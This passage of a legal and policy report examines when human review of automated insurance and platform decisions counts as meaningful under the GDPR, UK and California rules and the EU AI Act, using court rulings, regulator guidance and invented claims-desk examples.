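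In SCHUFA, the CJEU was worried about the gap that arises when the agency has the explanation but the bank takes the formal decision. Novak's case is different because her insurer both calculates the score and sends the refusal, so it can't send her elsewhere for the explanation. SCHUFA may still help her argue that the score decided her claim, but it's simpler to argue that the handler's involvement wasn't meaningful.

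### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Judges in Amsterdam have had to decide whether Uber's reviewers did enough when the company deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then took the final step. Internal protocols required the team to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information. On paper, this process was better than the one at Novak's insurer.

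In 2021, Uber successfully argued at first instance that a specialised team had investigated thoroughly before each deactivation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) reports. The judges held that the deactivations of three of the four drivers were solely automated and breached Article 22. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.

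WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber said a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. However, Uber had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", and it gave no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to before deciding whether to block them permanently.

The other driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account, and the judges found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened. An interview is limited evidence of this, since an employee can listen and then confirm what the software found. But it at least gave someone at Uber the chance to learn information the software didn't have.

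Uber lost because it could not show what the Kraków team had contributed, and a written protocol was not enough. The ruling does not establish that the team approved everything without thinking. An insurer in the same position would need evidence from individual files, such as a handler's notes or a record of a phone call, and preferably figures on how often handlers reject a recommendation.

### The 2026 fine

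In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber broke the prohibition on fully automated decisions and did not tell drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet.

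The CNIL, the French authority, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" for temporary deactivations over suspected fraud, and for both temporary and permanent deactivations over low customer ratings.

Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. However, PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover, less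 than half the legal maximum of 4 per cent.

The Dutch authority imposed the fine over decisions in which it found that no human took part. Its draft guidance on meaningful intervention, put out for consultation in 2025, deals with reviewers who rubber-stamp a result, so PPC Land goes too far in treating the fine as the start of that guidance's enforcement. The Amsterdam appeal ruling is the closer precedent for an insurer whose claims handler signs off on results too quickly.

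In imposing the fine, the authority treated short suspensions as significant decisions because drivers could not earn through Uber while suspended. Many insurers use software to detect fraud. If that software automatically froze a disabled customer's monthly payments until an investigator was free, the insurer would be in a similar position. Calling the freeze provisional would not help the insurer much if the customer couldn't pay her rent in the meantime.

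### Britain's rewritten rule

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the EU rule, organisations may take significant decisions by software alone only if an exception applies. British organisations may now generally take such decisions if they provide safeguards, though the law is stricter where the decision uses sensitive data such as health data.

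Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Parliament has therefore put into statute a test that EU authorities set out only in guidance. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

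Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation can make them only with the person's explicit consent or under narrower conditions involving a contract or legal authority. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

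A British motor insurer could therefore let software refuse an applicant without having to show that automation was necessary for the contract, as long as the insurer had an ordinary legal basis for using the data and offered the safeguards. Novak's insurer would benefit much less from the reform if it operated in Britain, because a claim for rehabilitation after a hip replacement almost always involves health data.

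The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. The guidance treats a decision as "based solely on automated processing" when it has no meaningful human involvement, and has separate chapters on the legal grounds, the safeguards and people's rights. It was still a consultation draft in June. The ICO says it will withdraw the previous version once the new one is final, and that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

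### California defines the human

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, as Rijo reports. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

To count as involved under the regulations, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Novak's handler would fail this test because she never opened the surgeon's letter, which was relevant. Giving her more authority or training her on the software would not change that if she still didn't look at the file.

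For most insurance decisions, though, the definition doesn't matter, because the duties apply only to "significant decisions" and the regulator removed insurance from that category before finalising the rules. The category still includes decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare services. Berg's home insurance would fall outside it. Novak could argue that refusing to pay for a clinic amounts to denying her healthcare, but the regulations define healthcare services in terms of diagnosis, prevention, treatment and care, and her insurer would reply that it pays for these services but doesn't provide them.

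### A cheap way round the rule

All of these rules give organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Suppose an insurer uses software to decide 60,000 claims a year and hires someone to spend 40 seconds approving each one. The approvals would take about 670 hours, less than half of a full-time working year. If they were enough to make the decisions human, the insurer could avoid the prohibition, the duty to explain the software's logic and the customer's right to human intervention by paying one part-time employee. Customers would be worse off than under an openly automated system with proper safeguards.

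Metikoš sees a similar problem even where the human involved does real work. The Amsterdam appeal court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. If a human formally decides but the algorithm plays a crucial part, the person affected loses that right, even though they have just as much reason to want an explanation. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

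In the EU, whether a machine made a decision alone depends mainly on what the person involved contributed, whatever their title. The authorities' guidelines and the Amsterdam ruling both apply this test, and the ruling also leaves it to the company to produce evidence of the person's contribution. Under SCHUFA, if a score determines the outcome, the company that produced it is still treated as having made an automated decision, even when an employee handles the case before the outcome reaches the customer.

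These two approaches can conflict. An underwriter might read every file before she looks at the score, yet reach the result it points to in 97 cases out of 100 because the score is very good. She is clearly involved under the Amsterdam court's approach, but 97 in 100 also resembles the "almost all cases" that made SCHUFA's score decisive. The better reading is probably that a score has a determining role only when people rely on it, since the question before the CJEU was about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score. Statistics alone can't show whether the underwriter relied on the score or independently agreed with it, so the insurer would need a record of what she had concluded before she saw it.

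A pending EU proposal would make it easier to automate decisions, which would reduce the incentive to pay someone to approve them as a formality. The European Commission published the proposal, a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, which still described it as a proposal in August 2026, the text makes clear that an organisation may decide by software alone even when a human could have taken the decision. An insurer could then rely more easily on its contract with the customer to justify automation, and customers could no longer argue that automation was unnecessary because an employee could have handled the case.

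Britain no longer has a general prohibition on decisions made by a machine alone, so a motor insurer there doesn't need a nominal human reviewer to get round one. The insurer can still avoid having to provide notices, hear representations and offer reviews by claiming that a person was involved, so much depends on how strictly the ICO and the courts interpret "meaningful" involvement. California's definition of human involvement is harder to satisfy with a token reviewer, at least for the decisions it covers. But if a reviewer does satisfy it, the rules don't apply to the decision, however much she relied on the software, and the applicant has no right under them to learn how the software works.

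## What does an overseer need for oversight to be meaningful?

A court assesses a reviewer's contribution after something has gone wrong, but an insurer setting up a claims desk has to know beforehand what its handlers need in order to contribute. The Global Privacy Assembly's September 2025 resolution lists six considerations: agency, clarity of role, knowledge and expertise, resources, timing and effectiveness, and evaluation and accountability. Under the resolution, "some or all" of these may affect whether oversight is meaningful, so an insurer can't treat the list as a checklist. Canada's privacy commissioner sponsored the text with thirteen other authorities, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained.

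### Six conditions at a claims desk

Agency means that overseers control their own decisions and can act on them without fear of repercussions. A handler who lacks agency may never press the override button. Suppose Vera Novak's insurer sends team leaders a weekly list of overrides, and last spring it made the two handlers with the most overrides explain them. The other handlers could conclude that it is safer to accept the system's refusals, even though nobody has told them to. The Assembly suggests a whistle-blowing procedure, but few people would use one to report a weekly list.

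An overseer also needs a clear role, which is easier to overlook. The role may be to assess a decision the system has made, to accept, reject or modify its recommendation, or to treat its output as one input among many. If the insurer doesn't say which, one handler might check Novak's score of 31 for an obvious blunder, while another might consider whether the patient needs a clinic. The first could easily uphold the refusal and the second overturn it, without either being careless.

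The Assembly's category of knowledge and expertise covers both the subject and the software. A former physiotherapist on the desk would understand how hard it is to live on a fourth floor without a lift after a hip replacement, but she may not know that the system skips scanned attachments. A colleague who knows the software well may not see why the surgeon's letter matters. The Assembly also wants overseers to be trained on their own biases before they start work, with regular refreshers.

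The resources an overseer needs include time, a reasonable workload, information about the system's logic and training data, and colleagues to consult. Where appropriate, the overseer should also be able to question the person affected. A three-minute phone call to Novak might have settled her claim. But the Assembly wants overseers to see only the personal information relevant to the decision, so a handler judging a hip operation should not read Novak's psychiatric history.

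Careful review can be wasted if it comes too late. If the insurer sends refusals in the evening and handlers read the files the next morning, even a careful handler will find the unopened letter only after Novak has received the refusal. The Assembly suggests that the process itself should hold decisions above a certain level of risk until a person has intervened.

The last condition concerns how the insurer judges its handlers. If it cuts a handler's bonus whenever a later reviewer reverses one of her overrides, she soon learns that agreeing with the software is safe, because she is rarely confronted with the wrong refusals she confirms. The Assembly's remedy is to judge overseers on diligence, but diligence is hard to measure. An insurer can record that a handler opened an attachment, but she may not have read it.

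The Assembly addresses all six conditions to the organisation. Telling handlers to be more careful satisfies none of them.

### Time, screens and pressure

An overseer needs enough time, which is the condition an insurer can most easily calculate. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a reviewer who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. She would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute. A claims handler with 90 files of 12 pages each in an eight-hour day has five minutes and twenty seconds per file. She would have to read more than two pages a minute, even if she spent no time on phone calls or writing.

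The AEPD groups its questions under four headings: whether the overseer has the authority to change the result, has suitable training, acts independently and diligently, and has the means to do the job, including a procedure for stepping in before the decision reaches the individual. Under independence, it looks for informal pressure. For example, an organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it or limit how many of the system's decisions they can dispute.

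The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, goes into more detail in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft from March 2025 with chapters on the human, technology and design, process, and governance. The draft's legal purpose is narrower than the Assembly's. It is meant to help organisations judge whether a person's involvement takes a decision outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. The authority calls it a tool rather than a checklist because some questions won't apply to every process.

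One of the authority's questions is whether the assessors, its word for the people who intervene, could make the decision without the algorithm. Novak's insurer could test this by giving handlers a few files with the score hidden and comparing the results. The authority also examines how the screen presents information. A red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none, and whatever appears first may influence how assessors judge the rest. The authority suggests adding randomly chosen people to those the algorithm has selected for checking, so that assessors can't assume every case deserves suspicion.

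An overseer's formal authority to change a decision may also mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct its results because the ministry would check any corrections. The regulator recognises that monitoring can discourage corrections even when the organisation means well. An insurer that counts overrides to see whether its handlers are using their own judgement may make them more reluctant to override.

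The Dutch authority published the final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The guidance kept the four-part structure, and its expectations include manageable workloads, real authority to override and monitoring of override rates. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), from the Dutch government, describes the aim as intervention that serves a practical purpose and isn't merely symbolic.

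### Twelve assumptions that can fail

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS describes twelve assumptions about automated systems and their overseers that it considers flawed or misleading. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to an invented claims desk.

| Assumption | How it could fail at a claims desk |
|---|---|
| The system will work in the conditions its designers expected | A hospital changes its form and the system misreads it |
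| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It scores Novak's file as though the letter did not exist |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | A score of 31 makes a good claim look weak |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The handler confirms whatever the system recommends |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Handlers expect trouble if they reject a refusal |
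| People and machines work better together | Handlers delay sound decisions and miss unsound ones |
| Overseers have a workable way to override | Confirming takes one click and rejecting takes nine screens |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | "Suitable for outpatient therapy" sounds sensible, so nobody looks further |
| Oversight can make up for the system's defects | The insurer tests the software less because somebody checks the results |
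| Overseers know what to do | Nobody has told them when to depart from the score |
| Overseers are able to do the task | Their attention has gone by the fifty-third file |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Their bonus depends on how many files they close |

Based on the fourth assumption, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system is deciding alone, and to oversee it accordingly, where people rely heavily on its recommendations. Novak's insurer would then have to look for errors across its refusals, even if handlers had confirmed them.

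The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations led to worse choices of treatment, yet it also recommends that systems explain their decisions. These positions are compatible if an explanation is something for the handler to check. The recommendation "Suitable for outpatient therapy" would be more useful if the screen also listed the documents the system had used, because the handler could then see that the surgeon's letter was missing.

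### What the overseer knows, can do and wants

The EDPS takes the idea of fitting intentions from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who combine psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. A person can usually be relied on to reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it, she knows about the risk and the action, she can carry the action out, and she wants to. That gives them four conditions:

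- Causal power is the power to establish "a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. It excludes pseudo-options, such as an override that the software reverses overnight. An option that is merely unattractive still counts, so a handler who would have to stay late to reject a refusal does have causal power.
- Epistemic access means having sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. The knowledge needn't be perfect.
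- Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can work so dull that no normal person could keep her mind on it.
- Fitting intentions are those that suit the role. The overseer intends to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests.

Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer effective if and only if she meets all four conditions, at least to the degree her setting requires. Competence isn't a fifth condition, because it is valuable for helping her meet the other four. They define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions.

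Under this formula, if the handler's screen gave no sign that Novak's file contained a letter, she lacked epistemic access and was not morally responsible for missing it. If she saw the attachment and ignored it to get home sooner, she may well have been responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some evidence that people see their own role in a similar way. In an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and felt less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one.

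This account's main addition to the regulators' lists is the overseer's intentions. The Assembly comes close when it asks organisations to judge diligence, but a handler can diligently pursue the wrong aim. In an insurance example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an intermediary tells both the algorithm's designers and its assessors not to decide too often in the policyholder's favour. More time and better training would not help the policyholder in that case, and might even make the assessors better at finding reasons to refuse.

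The EDPS sees the same failure in Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that used income data to demand money back from welfare recipients. Staff could in theory understand and override its output, but management set targets for the number of debt notices. An insurer can avoid setting such targets, but it can't inspect anyone's motives directly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

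Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. This makes their conditions hard to check in isolation. They count an overseer's knowledge as adequate when she knows enough to achieve her objectives, so an insurer checking whether a claims handler knows enough has to ask whether she could have prevented the harm.

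### Better conditions or better decisions?

The main disagreement is over whether to define good oversight by the overseer's position or by the results of the oversight. The Assembly and the Dutch and Spanish authorities mostly describe what an overseer should have. The EDPS includes results in its definitions of both "meaningful" and "effective" oversight, terms that Sterz and colleagues treat as synonyms. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. The EDPS considers oversight effective if it makes a real difference to results: less harm, fairer treatment, and decisions that are better, more reliable and more accountable.

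The first definition, from the EDPS, is surprisingly strict. Even if a handler reads every file and has full authority to change the result, her oversight isn't meaningful unless it improves the decisions. Most people would probably call such oversight meaningful but unsuccessful.

Gaube and colleagues also judge the effectiveness of oversight by its results, namely whether harms become less likely and less severe. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Their 2026 definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

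Oversight can work in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, the handler takes a file that the system can't deal with. For error detection, she must notice a wrong refusal and decide whether to override it. For synergy, she must correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that she and the system together do better than either would separately.

Gaube and colleagues still need conditions to explain how oversight becomes effective. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act. A suitable intervention must also exist. On this account, Novak's refusal went wrong at the second step, because the letter was in the file but the handler never noticed what it contained.

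Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both the 2024 conditions and the 2026 definition. An organisation can use the conditions to design oversight and the results to check whether the design worked. However, the same claims desk can pass one test and fail the other.

### Two insurers with the same system

Suppose two health insurers buy the same system, and in one month it recommends 1,000 refusals to each of them, 60 of which are wrong. Nearly all the errors occur because two hospitals use a discharge form with the "can manage stairs" box already ticked, and busy nurses forget to untick it.

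The first insurer follows the Assembly's list closely. Its handlers are former nurses who understand the software and have 25 minutes for each file. They can phone patients and stop a refusal before it goes out, and their manager judges them on diligence. But the files look complete and consistent, so the handlers rarely see a reason to phone the patients. They correct three of the 60 wrong refusals, and 57 patients lose treatment they should have had.

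The second insurer gives its handlers forty seconds per file, no training and a script they may not depart from. In the spring, one of its analysts noticed the ticked boxes and added a line to the script telling handlers to approve any claim from those two hospitals if the patient is over 70 and lives alone. Following the script, they reverse 45 of the wrong refusals and ten correct ones, and 15 patients wrongly lose treatment.

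The first desk passes a test based on working conditions but prevents almost no harm. The second reduces harm considerably, even though its handlers have no discretion and barely understand what they are approving.

Sterz and colleagues' account doesn't fully fit either side. The first insurer's handlers lacked epistemic access because they didn't know about the form, even though their employer had given them nearly everything on the regulators' lists. At the second insurer, the analyst looks like the effective overseer. Gaube and colleagues allow several people to share the work of oversight, so they can credit her. But her success doesn't make the handlers' forty-second checks meaningful, so good results for a whole claims department can hide a check that contributes nothing.

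### What an insurer has to show

To argue that a decision was not solely automated, an insurer needs evidence about the person who handled it. The second insurer's lower error rate would not help much. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to judge whether other information matters, and a fixed script leaves them none. The first insurer is in a stronger position under this rule, despite wrongly refusing nearly four times as many patients. That is uncomfortable, but the rule depends on whether a person really took part in the decision, not on whether the decision was correct.

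An insurer that wants to reduce harm also needs to measure it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that checklists may lead people to assume compliance without ensuring that oversight works. Testing oversight costs more and requires expertise that small firms may not have. They suggest combining the two by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. The first insurer shows a limit of this approach, because its checklist would have given a clear but misleading answer.

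Langer and colleagues also point out that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option. An insurer can guard against this by writing down its target before the system goes live. For rehabilitation claims, the target might be to cut wrong refusals from 60 to fewer than 20 in every 1,000 recommendations. The insurer might also name the person who will act if it misses that target.

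How much the conditions matter also depends on why the handlers are there. According to *Don't blame me*, limited knowledge and causal contribution may be less critical when the aim is to improve performance than when it is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. An insurer could therefore check approvals less closely, where the handler's main purpose is to speed up payment, and use the time saved to review refusals.

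When the results are poor, the insurer still has to decide whom to hold to account. The Global Privacy Assembly says overseers should answer for their diligence and the organisation for the decision. If that is right, the first insurer has no reason to discipline its handlers over the 57 patients. Its head of claims should find out why nobody compared refusals by hospital, and get the two hospitals to change their form.

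## What does the EU AI Act require at design and in use?

The insurer that refused to pay for Vera Novak's rehabilitation would probably not have to meet the AI Act's oversight rules. Those rules apply to high-risk AI systems, and the Act's entry for insurance covers only systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The software that scored Novak's claim judged whether her insurer should pay for treatment under her existing policy, which is neither risk assessment nor pricing.

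### Which insurance systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 5(c) covers "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. A system that recommends whether to offer someone life cover is therefore high-risk even if an actuary's fixed table then sets the price.

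Motor, home, travel and liability insurance are not on the Act's high-risk list. The home insurer that declined Jonas Berg because of a score it had bought therefore has no duties under Article 14. Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026), a specialist blog post, lists motor and property pricing first among the things most guides to the Act get wrong.

Recital 58, in the Act's preamble, explains why life and health insurance are singled out. Pricing in these lines can seriously affect people's livelihoods, and a badly designed system can exclude people or discriminate against them. The recital also keeps fraud detection provided for by EU law and the calculation of insurers' capital requirements out of the high-risk class. Software that an insurer has itself chosen to spot fraudulent claims may not count as fraud detection provided for by EU law. But the insurer hardly needs that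 exemption, since checking claims for fraud is neither risk assessment nor pricing in the ordinary sense.

Most other claims handling also falls outside point 5(c), but whether a system is high-risk can depend on who pays. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to grant, deny or reduce essential benefits and services. The Act counts healthcare among them. If Novak had applied to a public sickness fund for her three weeks in the clinic, the same software would probably have been high-risk.

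Whether Article 14 applies can also depend on what else the software is for. According to the law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is high-risk. If the company behind Novak's system also marketed it for setting renewal premiums in health insurance, the claims function would come under Article 14 as well. An insurer that wanted to avoid this would have a reason to buy two separate products.

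### The exceptions and the profiling rule

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The system must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting a life insurer's post into doctors' reports and bank forms.
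- It improves the result of work a person has already completed, such as the wording of an underwriter's finished letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating a medical report.

The Article 6(3) exception does not apply if the system profiles people, because then it is always high-risk. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's health, so estimating how long an applicant will live from their medical history is a fairly clear example. Software that only gives the underwriter a one-page summary with a green, amber or red flag also loses the exception, even if the vendor describes it as preparatory, because the flag is an evaluation of the applicant's health. In life and health underwriting, few tools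 other than clerical ones can use the exception.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class. If the system profiles people, it stays high-risk even if underwriters overturn half of its recommendations. Real human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but under the AI Act the use of the system triggers the rules, and human involvement is one of their requirements.

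A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and must register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, shortened the registration form but kept both duties. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

### What the vendor has to build

Suppose a software vendor sells a life insurer a system that reads an applicant's questionnaire and doctor's report, assigns a risk class from 1 to 10 and recommends a premium. Jonas Berg, 44, applies for €200,000 of cover to protect his mortgage. He takes a beta blocker for migraine. Most people on that drug in the vendor's training data had heart disease, so the system puts him in class 8 and recommends two and a half times the standard premium.

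Article 14 is addressed to providers, which here means the vendor. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with the help of a suitable interface. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not include the insurer's risk of underpricing policies.

Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The vendor can build them into the software, specify them for the insurer to carry out, or do both. A screen that shows which facts drove Berg's class is a built-in measure. A rule that a second underwriter checks any premium above twice the standard rate is a measure the insurer carries out. In both cases the vendor has to identify the measure before it puts the system on the market.

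Article 14(4) lists five things that the system, as delivered, must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. In Berg's case they might look like this:

- **Understand and monitor the system.** The underwriter needs to know its capacities and limitations well enough to notice when something is wrong. The vendor would have to disclose that the system reads the names of drugs but not the reasons for prescribing them.
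- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The vendor could have the screen ask for the underwriter's own risk class before it shows the system's. The Act doesn't prescribe this or any other method, and awareness is a modest goal, since a person can know about a bias and still have it.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** Class 8 means little by itself. A note that the beta blocker accounts for five of the eight points would send the underwriter back to the doctor's report.
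- **Disregard, override or reverse the output.** She must be able to do this "in any particular situation", so she needs a way to move Berg to class 3 without waiting for the vendor to change the model.
- **Intervene or stop the system.** It must come to a halt in a safe state. Here that could mean that unfinished applications go to a manual queue and nobody loses existing cover.

The vendor only has to make these things possible. Article 14 does not require the underwriter to approve Berg's premium, or even to look at his file, so a switch can be enough without a gate. The article requires confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

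Baum and Laux argue that this can protect people better than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, though it may sound weaker. Somebody who approves everything can satisfy the wording of the GDPR rule, whereas Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Courts and data protection authorities have since interpreted the GDPR rule as requiring more than its wording does, so the two rules differ less in practice than on paper.

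Effective oversight is also harder to verify than a signature. Bauer notes that the ability to override doesn't show in the output and decays when the system is good. If the underwriter has rightly agreed with the system on her last 400 files, nobody can tell from those files whether she would catch the mistake in Berg's. A regulator can see that the insurer appointed and trained her, but Bauer considers that poor evidence of what she can do.

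### What the insurer has to do

The insurer is the deployer, and most of its duties are in Article 26. It must follow the vendor's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and tell applicants like Berg that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

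Insurers and other financial institutions fulfil the Act's duty to monitor by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. They must still assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires. An underwriter who needs head office's permission to go below the recommended premium may be competent and well trained, but she probably lacks the required authority.

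The July 2026 amendment relaxed the related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 26. A life insurer may therefore offer most employees a general course, but it must still ensure that the people who oversee the underwriting system are competent to do so.

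Article 27 adds an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights, which the deployer must complete before first use. Most private companies with high-risk systems don't have to do one unless they provide public services. Life and health insurers do, as do lenders that use AI to score creditworthiness. The insurer must describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
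- how it will carry out human oversight;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

The insurer then notifies the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, of the results. Much of this assessment overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. Since the amendment, an insurer may refer to that document or copy parts of it, and the EU's AI Office must supply a template questionnaire. This saves work, but an insurer that copies too freely may never address oversight, because a data protection assessment can be complete without explaining who can overrule the premium.

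An insurer can't easily check whether its premiums disadvantage an ethnic minority if it isn't allowed to use data on ethnicity. The amendment's new Article 4a allows, but doesn't require, deployers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only when other data won't do, and under strict safeguards.

In the example, the work could divide as follows:

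| Task | Vendor | Life insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Known weakness with prescriptions | Discloses it in the instructions for use | Trains underwriters to check why the applicant takes the drug |
| Reliance on the score | Designs a screen that doesn't encourage it | Allows enough time per file and watches how often underwriters agree |
| Override | Builds a function that works on a single file | Lets underwriters use it without permission |
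| Stop | Builds a halt that loses no applications | Names who may halt the system and staffs the manual queue |
| Problems after launch | Collects reports from all its customers and fixes the model | Reports problems and suspends use if necessary |
| Impact on rights | Supplies information about the system | Completes the assessment and notifies the authority |

This division works only if the vendor understands its own product. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a hiring system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs and score applicants. The company that builds such a system must meet the Act's requirements, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. If so, the deployer also lacks that information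 and struggles to oversee the system, and the applicant lacks it too.

The same could happen to Berg if the vendor used a language model bought from a supplier to read doctors' reports and didn't know how often it confused migraine with heart disease. The Act requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. The amendment states that this requirement covers AI models and adds fines for breaches. A small vendor may still struggle to get much of this from a very large supplier.

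The insurer can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An insurer that bought software for motor pricing and then used it to process life insurance applications would take on the vendor's duties under Article 14. The vendor would have to help with documents and access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not make the system high-risk.

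### What Berg can ask for

Article 86 gives Berg a right to an explanation if the insurer bases its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on him, and he must consider that it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. The insurer then has to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A premium of two and a half times the standard rate, on cover his bank requires, would have a good chance of qualifying.

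The right applies whether or not a human took part in the decision, so it fills much of the gap that Metikoš found in the GDPR for decisions formally made by an employee. Even if the underwriter had thought hard about Berg's file before following the system, he could still ask how the system had influenced her.

But Article 86 gives him only a right to an explanation. To demand a new decision or a conversation with the underwriter, he would need the GDPR or insurance law. Novak can't use Article 86 at all, because her private insurer's claims system isn't high-risk.

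### When the duties start

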